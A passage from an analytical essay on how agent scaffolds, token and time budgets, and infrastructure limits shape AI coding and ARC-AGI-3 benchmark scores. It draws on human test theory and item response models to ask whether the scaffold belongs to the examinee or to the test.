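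However, that result depends on the slice. On the primary slice at Level 2, Haiku is more sensitive than Opus in both points and logits. GPT-5.5, which had the highest score with ReAct, has the smallest gap at Level 2 on either slice. Starace's regression rejects the hypothesis that the loops affect all five models equally (p < 0.0001 on every slice). The data are therefore good evidence that sensitivity doesn't steadily decline as models improve, but weak evidence that it grows.

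Two narrower predictions also did poorly. Starace expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. On the primary slice, the advantage at Level 2 was clear only for Haiku and Opus. On the robust slice, it was clear for all three Claude models, while the advantages of 6 points for Gemini and 2 points for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace also expected plan-then-execute to have its largest advantage over ReAct on questions with attached documents. This held in one of the ten combinations of model and level, but not on the robust slice, and the pattern was reversed in four others. This was a weak test because only 16 questions had such documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

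The unequal tools are a more serious problem than the error. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two loops had web search and a text editor. Any gap between ReAct and another loop may therefore come partly from the tools, including the 28-point gap for Opus. Planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute had the same tools, and Opus's scores with them differ by 1 point on the robust slice and 4 on the primary slice. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Starace also found that agents made 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 in the other loops. The browser may also explain this, because an agent may need several browser actions to find what one search returns.

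With the same tools, the choice of loop made a clear difference for two models, in opposite directions. On the robust slice, Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with plan-then-execute, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with plan-then-execute. The rater's checks may explain Haiku's result, but Starace did not test why the models differed.

Starace also departed from the registered plan by running every model without private reasoning to save money. This applied to all the loops, but a separate planning step may help less when a model already plans in private. There is some evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the scaffold. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. With 45 tasks, 11 points is only about five repairs, so this is weak evidence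 at most.

### Limits on steps, output and time

A scaffold can lower a score because its budget is too small for the way it works. In an example from *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models had to write a missing method in a file. With a limit of ten steps, they did worse inside an agent scaffold than without one. The scaffold did not show them the file's contents, so they had to use some of their steps to read it. When the researchers raised the limit to 75 steps for one model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, it matched its result without a scaffold. An evaluator who tested only the ten-step version could conclude that the model was poor at agent work, when it had mostly run out of steps.

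Most scaffolds also limit the length of a single response, and the control loop determines what happens when a response reaches that limit. Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate on the 445 repair tasks was 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that the limit had cut off responses in 52 of the Claude Code attempts, after which the scaffold prompted the model to continue. OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response. Of those attempts, 33 failed.

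Liu and Han then reran 73 affected tasks twice under each of two limits. OpenCode succeeded in 86 of 146 attempts with the smaller limit and 99 with the larger one (p = 0.076). The gain is six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set. The limit therefore explains only part of the deficit, unless the larger one still cut off many responses.

A time limit penalises slow steps, whatever the cause. On the server that Liu and Han used for the Qwen models, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long as in the other scaffolds because of how its requests used the server's cache. They generally gave it twice as much time, since with equal limits a slow run would have had about half as many steps. However, a tight limit does not always lower the score. Nine OpenCode attempts at the hard repairs ran out of time, but giving OpenCode the longer limit changed its number of successes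 by only one.

### Tokens per solved task

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported the largest difference in token use among these studies. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each combination of model and scaffold had one 15-minute attempt at each of 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They divided each run's total tokens, including those used in failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved.

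| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen | Solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while their success rates with the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. With 50 tasks, even the 8-point difference is barely distinguishable from zero, as its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18. The paper's tally of failures also conflicts with that 8-point figure. For MiniMax, it lists 17 solved tasks with Goose and 22 with OpenCode, a difference of 10 points.

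The token figures need more caution than the success rates. Vats and Golev used the totals that each scaffold reports, and Goose reports a single number without separating input from output. With Qwen, that number is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. If Goose sends its instructions and the history with every call, as agent scaffolds normally do, 750 tokens is implausibly low. Goose may have left out cached text or reported only the last call. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose does report a total, but the totals can't be compared if they count different things. They counted tokens the same way for the other two scaffolds, and OpenCode used 1.4 times as many per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

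Liu and Han priced each run's tokens at the vendor's rates and found smaller differences. The most expensive of their three scaffolds cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much per attempt as the cheapest, depending on the model and tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and there was no detectable difference in success. If an evaluator caps tokens or money, the agent in the more expensive scaffold will reach the cap after less work.

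Agents also failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. In Goose, they often stopped without a working solution. In OpenHands-SDK, they more often submitted wrong solutions, and in OpenCode, they more often ran out of time than out of turns. Vats and Golev regard these patterns as properties of the scaffolds because they recur with both models. But the budget settings produced part of the pattern, since Goose and OpenHands-SDK had a limit of 40 turns and OpenCode had no turn limit. The pattern also did not fully recur. Vats and Golev attribute eight of Goose's failures with MiniMax to the turn limit, but only one with Qwen.

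### Terminal-Bench under six resource settings

Memory and processor limits are part of the test's infrastructure rather than the scaffold, but they restrict an agent much as a budget does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of their effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. Their system stopped a task's container, the sealed-off environment in which the task runs, as soon as it used more than the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short excesses.

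The engineers kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

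Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but did not measurably raise the success rate (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Above three times, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, so more than half of the gain must have come from something other than fewer crashes. Anthropic attributes this part of the gain to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

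A memory limit can favour one model over another, as in a task that asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and avoid the problem. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools benefit from a generous one.

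The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Its staff have also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this. Anthropic recommends that test designers specify both a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system stops the container for each task, and choose them so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Until evaluators do this, it advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points.

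### One scaffold over 35 releases

A scaffold's developers may change its tools, prompts and limits between tests, even when an evaluator keeps to one named scaffold. Qwen Code's developers published about ten releases a week, counting test builds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 regular releases, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, twice each on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that it could not change. They left out one release, 0.0.11, because a bug made most of its tools unavailable.

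The success rate averaged 30.5% and did not rise significantly over the series (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). The highest score, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The standing instructions and tool definitions had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, resending the longer history each time.

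Scores for single releases ranged from 23% to 39%, and some of that spread is chance. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about √(0.123 / 2 / 100), or 2.5 points, for a release's average over 100 attempts. If all 35 releases were equally good, chance alone would spread their scores over about 10 points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, although it is hard to tell which. Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the similarity of the two runs that randomness in the model played no part.

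The ten-minute limit on each attempt may also partly explain the flat trend, because later releases needed more turns and their agents may have run out of time more often. A stronger model might have made better use of the newer features. But Liu and Han found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model. On the 45 hard repairs, its result in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier was within one task of its result in the current release.

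Neighbouring releases can differ even when the trend over many releases is flat. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0 of Qwen Code, the success rate rose from 26% to 33% and token use more than doubled, from 259,000 to 599,600 per task. The seven-point rise is about twice the standard deviation of a difference between two such averages, so it may be partly chance, but the increase in tokens is far too large to be chance. With a cap of 400,000 tokens per task, an average run would have finished in the older version but been cut short in the newer one. An evaluator who recorded only the name "Qwen Code" could not trace the difference to the scaffold.

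## Whether the scaffold is part of the examinee or part of the test

Qwen3-Next-80B solves about 30% of a set of repair tasks when it runs in the Qwen Code scaffold. If that figure describes the model alone, Qwen Code is part of the test, like the clock in an exam room, but if it describes the model and Qwen Code together, Qwen Code is part of the examinee. Exam designers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because some candidates need aids that, in other cases, would do the work the candidate is supposed to do.

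### Aids in human testing

A test of people has an examinee, whose ability the score describes, and an instrument, which is the questions and marking rules. It also has testing conditions, such as the time limit, room and permitted aids, which the tester supplies or holds constant. Test designers call the ability they want to measure the construct. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) uses "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from anything else. If a student fails a history exam because the print is too small to read, the small print has added construct-irrelevant variance to the scores.

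The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main US rulebook for test makers, distinguishes accommodations from modifications. According to the American Educational Research Association's briefing *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, an accommodation keeps the construct that the test is meant to measure and gives comparable scores. A modification changes the construct, so the scores may not be comparable. On an arithmetic test, large print is an accommodation because a student who can now read 47 × 86 still has to multiply. A calculator is a modification because it does the multiplication for the student.

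In a physics exam, the same calculator might barely change what is being measured. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2025) lists calculators among the common accommodations, along with large print and extra time. We have to say what a test should measure before we can classify an aid.

Lovett divides the skills a candidate needs into target skills, which the test should measure, and access skills, which the candidate needs to take the test. In an exam on test theory, calculating the standard error of a score is a target skill, while filling in the circles on the answer sheet is an access skill. Accommodations should make up for missing access skills, never for missing target skills. Lovett adds that in practice it is often unclear whether scores with and without an aid are comparable, so testers have to find out by experiment.

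Test designers can check whether an accommodation is appropriate by also giving it to people who do not need it. It should help candidates with the relevant disability much more than it helps others. If it helps everyone, it may be doing part of the work that the test should measure. Or the original conditions may have been needlessly strict, in which case the designers should consider giving the aid to everyone. For example, they could set a generous time limit if the test is not meant to measure speed.

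Measurement invariance is a formal version of this kind of fairness. It holds when examinees of equal ability have equal chances on an item, whatever group they belong to or condition they are tested in:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \theta, g) = P(\text{success} \mid \theta),$$

where θ is ability and *g* is the group or condition. If the model is the examinee, *g* can stand for the scaffold. A large scaffold effect breaks invariance for anyone who compares scores across scaffolds. A comparison within one scaffold can break it too, if the scaffold suits one model better than another of equal ability. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, make a similar point about people. They locate most fairness problems in the way a test's features interact with those of the people taking it, and not in the people themselves.

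Testers also have to decide whether to measure an examinee's best performance or typical performance. A driving test comes closer to measuring how well someone can drive than how they usually drive. An agent's best performance is what it achieves with a good scaffold and a generous budget, and its typical performance is what users get from it in everyday work.

### Three answers

ARC Prize's leaderboard treats the model as the examinee and the scaffold as a testing condition. The Decoder reported when ARC-AGI-3 launched that the foundation wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a task-specific system. The distinction mattered in tests with Duke University, where Claude Opus 4.6, running in a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one. On the known game, the scaffold's strategies apparently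 did work that the model would otherwise have had to do itself. The tests covered only one model and two games, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

A practical argument also supports this view: a finding about the model should stay useful for longer and apply to more products than a finding about one release of a scaffold. The weights of a released model stay fixed, while a scaffold such as Qwen Code can change several times a week.

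The better objection to a task-specific scaffold is that its knowledge doesn't transfer to new tasks. The human effort in it cannot be the whole objection, because people also choose a model's training data and could include games that resemble the test. A harder problem for this view is that no neutral condition exists. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI. But people keep their thoughts between button presses, while the original harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The models could also keep notes, but the human players had no scratch pad.

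Even standard conditions can change. The policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but every Astra run that ARC Prize reported cost more.

Others treat the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together, as the examinee. A model that cannot open a file without a scaffold has no score of its own on a file-editing task, and people who use agents benefit from both parts. OpenAI argues that benchmarks "rarely measure AI models in isolation", because they also measure choices about settings, harness and prompts. Evaluators who take this view don't need to find a neutral scaffold, but their result applies only to the agent they tested. After the developer updates the scaffold, the old score describes a product that may no longer be on sale, and another company that puts the same model in its own scaffold learns little from it.

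A third answer is that what counts as the examinee depends on how the score will be used. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, recommend that a leaderboard meant to predict typical performance fix the scaffold to the one people will use. A leaderboard meant to find maximum capability under ideal conditions should run each model in several scaffolds and take the best result. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works needs to use the same scaffold for the old and new models.

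Taking the best of several scores biases the result upward because it favours lucky runs. If five scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 1.7 points too high, so the evaluator should rerun the winning scaffold before reporting its score. A developer could also look at the scores first and then choose the use that makes its product look best, so the third answer works only if the evaluator states the use before the test. With that condition, it seems the most defensible of the three, since buyers, researchers and safety evaluators need to know different things.

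### OpenAI, Chollet and the settings for ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's complaint about the official harness draws on two of these answers. When OpenAI writes that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion came from the harness rather than the model, it treats the model as the examinee and the harness as the equivalent of small print on an exam. But it also recommends testing with its own settings because they best match real-world use in ChatGPT and Codex, which is an argument about an agent's typical performance. Both arguments favour the same settings here, but they would favour different ones if most customers used OpenAI's models in products that discarded the reasoning.

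ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised approach for its official scores, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute is over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If it did, using the same procedure for both companies would have given Anthropic's models an aid that OpenAI's models lacked.

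François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, rules out harnesses that were made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to everyone who uses the provider's interface. He acknowledges a "potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

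Chollet's rule is stricter than usual practice in human testing. Rodriguez and Thurlow note that people commonly recommend practice with unfamiliar question formats, so that candidates know how to respond, and they object most strongly to practice on the live questions. His rule also excludes knowledge of the format. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-3, because figuring out how an unfamiliar game works is a large part of what the benchmark should measure.

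The rule depends on where an aid came from and who can use it, whereas the distinction between accommodations and modifications depends on how the aid affects the construct. ARC Prize wants to measure four components of intelligence, which are exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Remembering one's own reasoning is not among them, so retained reasoning looks like an accommodation, such as large print. But ARC Prize also says that under the Standard harness the model is responsible for choosing what to preserve in its notes, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. If choosing what to write down is a target skill, retained reasoning is closer to a modification, such as the calculator.

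ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. It says the Standard harness addresses how models compare, and the Provider Adapter harness addresses what a model can do with its provider's own features. In effect, ARC Prize treats the scaffold as part of the examinee or part of the test depending on how the score will be used. Its decision to label every score with the harness resembles flagging, the exam bodies' term for marking a score obtained under changed conditions. Lovett calls flagging a problematic solution for people. A flag can reveal that a candidate has a disability, a privacy concern that doesn't apply to models.

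The adapter also makes the test worse at separating stronger performance from weaker. With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on its reasoning effort, but with the adapter it was close to 100% at every effort setting. An accommodation such as large print would not normally bring nearly all candidates to full marks, so the adapter may be solving part of the task. The games may also simply be easy for Astra once it can remember its reasoning. In either case, the adapter scores are of little use for comparing strong models.

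Chollet's rule does not settle the case of Strands Agents, which says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its open-source scaffold and basic tools such as a shell, text search and file operations. The official score is 30.16%. The higher score is the vendor's own claim, and the comparison is probably between public and semi-private games, because ARC Prize restricts access to the semi-private ones. The scaffold fits the spirit of Chollet's rule because it is general-purpose and open to everyone, but it is more than a setting in a provider's interface. It also lets the model run code, which human players could not do and which ARC Prize's policy disables by default. Whether this is an accommodation depends on whether ARC-AGI-3 should measure planning by any means or only without a computer.

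### Ability, difficulty and the scaffold in one equation

The Rasch model, the simplest model in a branch of statistics called item response theory, gives each examinee an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale. The probability of success is

$$P = \sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logit of this probability is simply θ − β, so an examinee whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

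Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta).$$

This form bears directly on the dispute about the examinee, because the same sum can be grouped in two ways:

$$(\theta_m + \theta_s) - \beta = \theta_m - (\beta - \theta_s).$$

A scaffold's contribution θ_s can be added to the model's ability θ_m or subtracted from the task's difficulty β. The predictions are identical because both depend on θ_m + θ_s − β. As long as results fit this additive form, evaluators cannot use them to determine whether the scaffold belongs to the examinee or to the test, and have to decide on other grounds.

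Suppose model A has an ability of 1.0 and model B an ability of 0.5, a weak scaffold contributes 0 and a strong one 1.0, and every task has a difficulty of 1.0.

| | Weak scaffold (0) | Strong scaffold (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (1.0) | 50% | 73% |
| Model B (0.5) | 38% | 62% |

A scores 12 points higher than B with the weak scaffold and 11 points higher with the strong one. But if A's developer reports a result from the weak scaffold and B's developer reports one from the strong scaffold, readers see 50% for A and 62% for B, so B seems better by 12 points.

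In the additive form, no scaffold can reverse the order of A and B. For any scaffold *s* and any task, A's logit minus B's is

$$(\theta_A + \theta_s - \beta) - (\theta_B + \theta_s - \beta) = \theta_A - \theta_B = 0.5.$$

The scaffold and task terms cancel. σ always rises with its input, so A is more likely to succeed on every task and has a higher expected score on any set of tasks. B can outscore A in the same scaffold only by chance. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, this would happen in the weak scaffold about one time in 30. With 500 tasks, it would happen less than once in 10,000 tests.

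A real reversal needs an interaction, a term γ_ms that belongs to one pairing of model and scaffold:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s + \gamma_{ms} - \beta).$$

If B gets an extra 0.8 logits in the strong scaffold and A gets nothing extra, B's success rate there rises to 79%, ahead of A's 73%. Any extra above 0.5 logits, the gap in ability between the models, would put B ahead. A scaffold that helps more on some tasks than on others doesn't change the ranking if it helps A and B equally. For example, a memory feature that adds 2 logits for both models on long tasks and nothing on short ones leaves A ahead on both kinds of task.

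With an interaction term, how much the scaffold eases the test varies by model, so measurement invariance fails even when all the models use the same scaffold. Accommodations for people are likewise meant to help candidates who face a barrier more than those who don't. The additive form therefore leaves out the case that matters most for fairness, in which a scaffold removes an obstacle for one company's models but does little for another's.

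### How well the additive form fits

Ge and colleagues fitted the additive form to public results from four coding benchmarks. Two of these used the same scaffold for every model, so only the other two, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, provided information about differences between scaffolds. The Terminal-Bench team ran every model in one scaffold, Terminus 2, and other teams submitted results from scaffolds they chose. As a check, Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from the Terminus 2 results alone, using the plain Rasch model, and again from all the results, using the additive form. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974.

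The researchers warn against reading too much into this correlation. The data contained 38 models in 112 model-scaffold combinations, or about three scaffolds per model, one of which was Terminus 2. With so few scaffolds per model, the additive form hardly restricts the fit, which may explain the high correlation. The Terminus 2 results also went into both sets of estimates, so some agreement was inevitable.

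A harder test was to predict the results of agents left out of the fit, when the model and the scaffold had each appeared in other combinations. The score is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive form scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a Rasch model fitted to data that included the results being predicted. The corresponding scores on Terminal-Bench were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935. The additive form is therefore good at predicting which tasks a new combination of a model and scaffold already in the fit will solve.

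The plain sum rules out reversals, but its fit doesn't show that they are rare, because a form that allows them fit the data equally well. Ge and colleagues also tried giving each model its own sensitivity to scaffolds, λ_m, so that ability is θ_m + λ_mθ_s. On a related test with SWE-bench Verified, this form scored 0.939, the same as the plain sum. In the example above, it produces a reversal if A's sensitivity is 0.2 and B's is 1, because A then solves 55% of the tasks in the strong scaffold and B solves 62%.

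The measure is probably too coarse to separate them. Estimated model abilities range from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while all but one of the published scaffold values lie between −1.2 and 1.5. Because the models are so far apart, errors in the scaffold term have little effect on the ranking of successes and failures. Even a form that used only the larger of the two abilities scored 0.937.

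Many of the scaffold values are also unreliable, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data. For these, the estimate is roughly the agent's ability minus the model's, so it includes noise and any special fit between that model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues note that scaffolds seen once with a capable model tend to have high values. They also say that ability decomposes "without pairwise interaction terms", but this means that a statistical model without those terms predicts well, which is not evidence that there are no interactions.

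### A model trained inside its own scaffold

Ge and colleagues expect the additive form may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues describe how this could happen at Anthropic, which can train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude's behaviour. Joint training would give that pairing a positive γ in the equation. Other companies could not easily copy the advantage, because they cannot afford to train a large model for their own scaffold.

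It is uncertain whether Claude has such an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but they say their data cannot show that joint training was the cause. Ge and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Factory Droid, Letta Code, Terminus 2 and Goose than in Claude Code. Claude Code ranked 65th among the 72 scaffolds, with an estimated value of −0.71.

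If joint training matters, it is unclear what a fair test looks like. Lovett gives the example of a law graduate with a brain injury that affects motor control, who takes the bar exam on a laptop because the exam should measure knowledge of law, not handwriting. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned one scaffold's tools should be tested with those tools, unless adapting to new tools is part of what the test is meant to measure. Developers can help by explaining how to set up their scaffolds. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex scaffold.

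But testing every model only in its own scaffold makes it impossible to separate the models' effects from the scaffolds' effects. The results give only the sums θ_A + θ_a for A in its scaffold *a* and θ_B + θ_b for B in its scaffold *b*, which were 1.0 and 1.5 in the earlier example. These sums fit the original explanation, in which A is the better model and has the worse scaffold. They fit equally well if B is the better model, at 1.0 against 0.5, and both scaffolds contribute 0.5. More tasks or more attempts would not help, because the expected score on every task is the same under both explanations. Motor racing has the same problem, and fans can begin to separate driver from car only because teammates drive similar cars and drivers change teams.

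The remedy is to run both models in both scaffolds. If *L* is the logit of the success rate, the evaluator can then calculate

$$D = (L_{Aa} - L_{Ab}) - (L_{Ba} - L_{Bb}).$$

In the additive form, *D* is zero apart from noise. It is positive when the models are better matched to their own scaffolds than to each other's. A positive *D* wouldn't prove that joint training was responsible, since A might do badly in *b* because *b* doesn't request A's stored reasoning, a fault that is quick to fix.

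Sometimes an evaluator cannot run all four combinations, because a developer keeps its scaffold private or allows only its own models in it. The evaluator can then compare the two agents but has no basis for saying which model is better. If all four can be run and *D* is large, the evaluator should report each model's score in each scaffold, because a single number per model would mislead readers. A score from the developer's own scaffold would be too optimistic for a customer who uses a different one. Lovett describes the same problem for people, whose results with an accommodation may not carry over to a job without it.

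### A model that writes its own tools

So far, someone other than the model has written the scaffold. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a research scaffold that let the model run its own code in a sandbox. Astra built a different set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for moves. In a maze game called tu93, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the board.

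ARC Prize interprets the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter. That is right for the interpreter, which the tester supplied and which carries out long searches without error. The maze program is different because Astra wrote it during the test. An examiner would give a student credit for a formula worked out in the margin, but not for one on a card the student brought in. It seems reasonable to likewise count whatever the model makes during the run, from materials that every examinee has, as the model's work.

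Astra's behaviour in the Standard harness supports this rule. It could not run code there, but the shorthand in its notes was also a tool it made itself. An entry such as "retract10 to2" recorded a planned change to one of the game's mechanisms, and ARC Prize counts the shorthand as evidence of the model's ability. The maze program differs mainly in that a computer carries out the steps instead of the model.

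The rule gives a clear answer only if the scaffold starts empty. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in its open-source competition to The Duck, in which a small open model plays each game by writing and running Python. People designed The Duck to turn each game into a coding problem, so a good result reflects their idea as well as the model's programs. The competition ranks whole submissions, which suits The Duck better than ranking models would. ARC Prize uses the same family of games to test models on a leaderboard and agents in the competition.

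Tools that survive from one task to the next cause a further difficulty. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, describes an agent that improves its own scaffold during an ARC-AGI-3 run, and compares it with Hermes, another agent that updates its skills as it works. Neither agent received the rules or the source code of the games, so whatever they learned about a particular game had to come from play. But when an agent keeps its skills between tasks, its ability changes during the test. The additive form then needs a scaffold term that depends on time:

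$$P_t = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s(t) - \beta).$$

The order of the tasks now affects the score, even when the agent and the tasks are the same. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.0 and its scaffold contributes nothing on the first task and 1.0 on the second. If an easy task (β = 0) comes before a hard one (β = 2), the success rates are 73% and 50%, an average of 62%. In the opposite order, they are 27% on the hard task and 88% on the easy one, an average of 57%.

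Learning within an ARC-AGI-3 game is part of what the benchmark should measure, because later levels build on earlier ones. The agent should therefore keep the tools it writes from level to level. An evaluator who wants a separate score for each game should delete the tools when the game ends. If the evaluator wants to know how an agent improves over weeks of use, they should keep the tools and report the order of the games and the score for each. To find out how much of the ability has moved into the tools, the evaluator could copy them into a weaker model's scaffold. If that model then solved the same games, the tools would be working as part of its scaffold, even though another model had written them.

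## How much of the difference between scores comes from the scaffold

When one agent outscores another, the cause may be the model, the scaffold or the match between them. Researchers can estimate how much each contributes by running several models in several scaffolds, but their estimates differ. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as models did. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the scaffold barely affected the best scores on AI research tasks and did not change how the models ranked.

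### Splitting the variance

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. For scores in percentage points, its unit is the squared point, and its square root is the standard deviation in ordinary points. If every model runs in every scaffold, an evaluator can split the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* into four parts:

$$B_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + g_{mh}.$$

Here μ is the average of the whole grid. The model term *a* is the distance between that model's average and μ, the scaffold term *b* is the same distance for the scaffold, and the interaction *g* is whatever remains. In a complete grid, the three variances add up exactly to the variance of the scores:

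$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(g).$$

This resembles the additive ability model with an interaction term, but it uses percentage points rather than logits. A gain of one logit adds more points to a score near 50% than to one near 0% or 100%, so a scaffold that helps every model equally in logits still produces some interaction in points. If each combination runs only once, *g* also includes random noise. With repeated runs, the evaluator can estimate the noise and subtract it.

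### One scaffold for all models

Testing all models in one scaffold takes far fewer runs than testing each model in several. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 simulated work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, which took 19,180 runs. A single scaffold would have needed 2,740.

In a fixed scaffold *h*, the expected gap between models A and B is

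$$(a_A - a_B) + (g_{Ah} - g_{Bh}).$$

This is the right figure for anyone who will use that scaffold. But a tester cannot tell from the test how much of the gap comes from the second bracket, or therefore whether the gap would hold in another scaffold. In Goose, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 52.7 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9, so a tester who used only Goose would have found that Gemma scored about twice as high. In OpenCode, Qwen scored higher, 65.1 to 59.3. Yao and colleagues traced some of Qwen's failures to its choice of tools and to runs that stalled after the agent had recovered from an error.

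Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest agents can do. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. A standard scaffold is enough only if the scaffold's effect on scores differs little between models, which cannot be checked by testing with a single scaffold. Testing several models in the same scaffold used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier results for the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold.

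Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models, each with the same two or more scaffolds, while holding the task order, environment, scoring and stopping rules constant. Each combination also needs more than one run. With single runs, the score difference between two scaffolds will almost always vary from one model to the other by chance, even when the true difference is the same for both.

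### The May 2026 grid

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.1 from Z.ai in three scaffolds they designed. The minimal scaffold keeps the full history, passes on raw error messages, never retries a failed tool call and accepts an empty patch. The improved scaffold summarises old steps, retrieves the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full scaffold adds a self-check after every step, checks for loops and can return to an earlier state. Every agent could take up to 50 steps per task. The table gives the percentage of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

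| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
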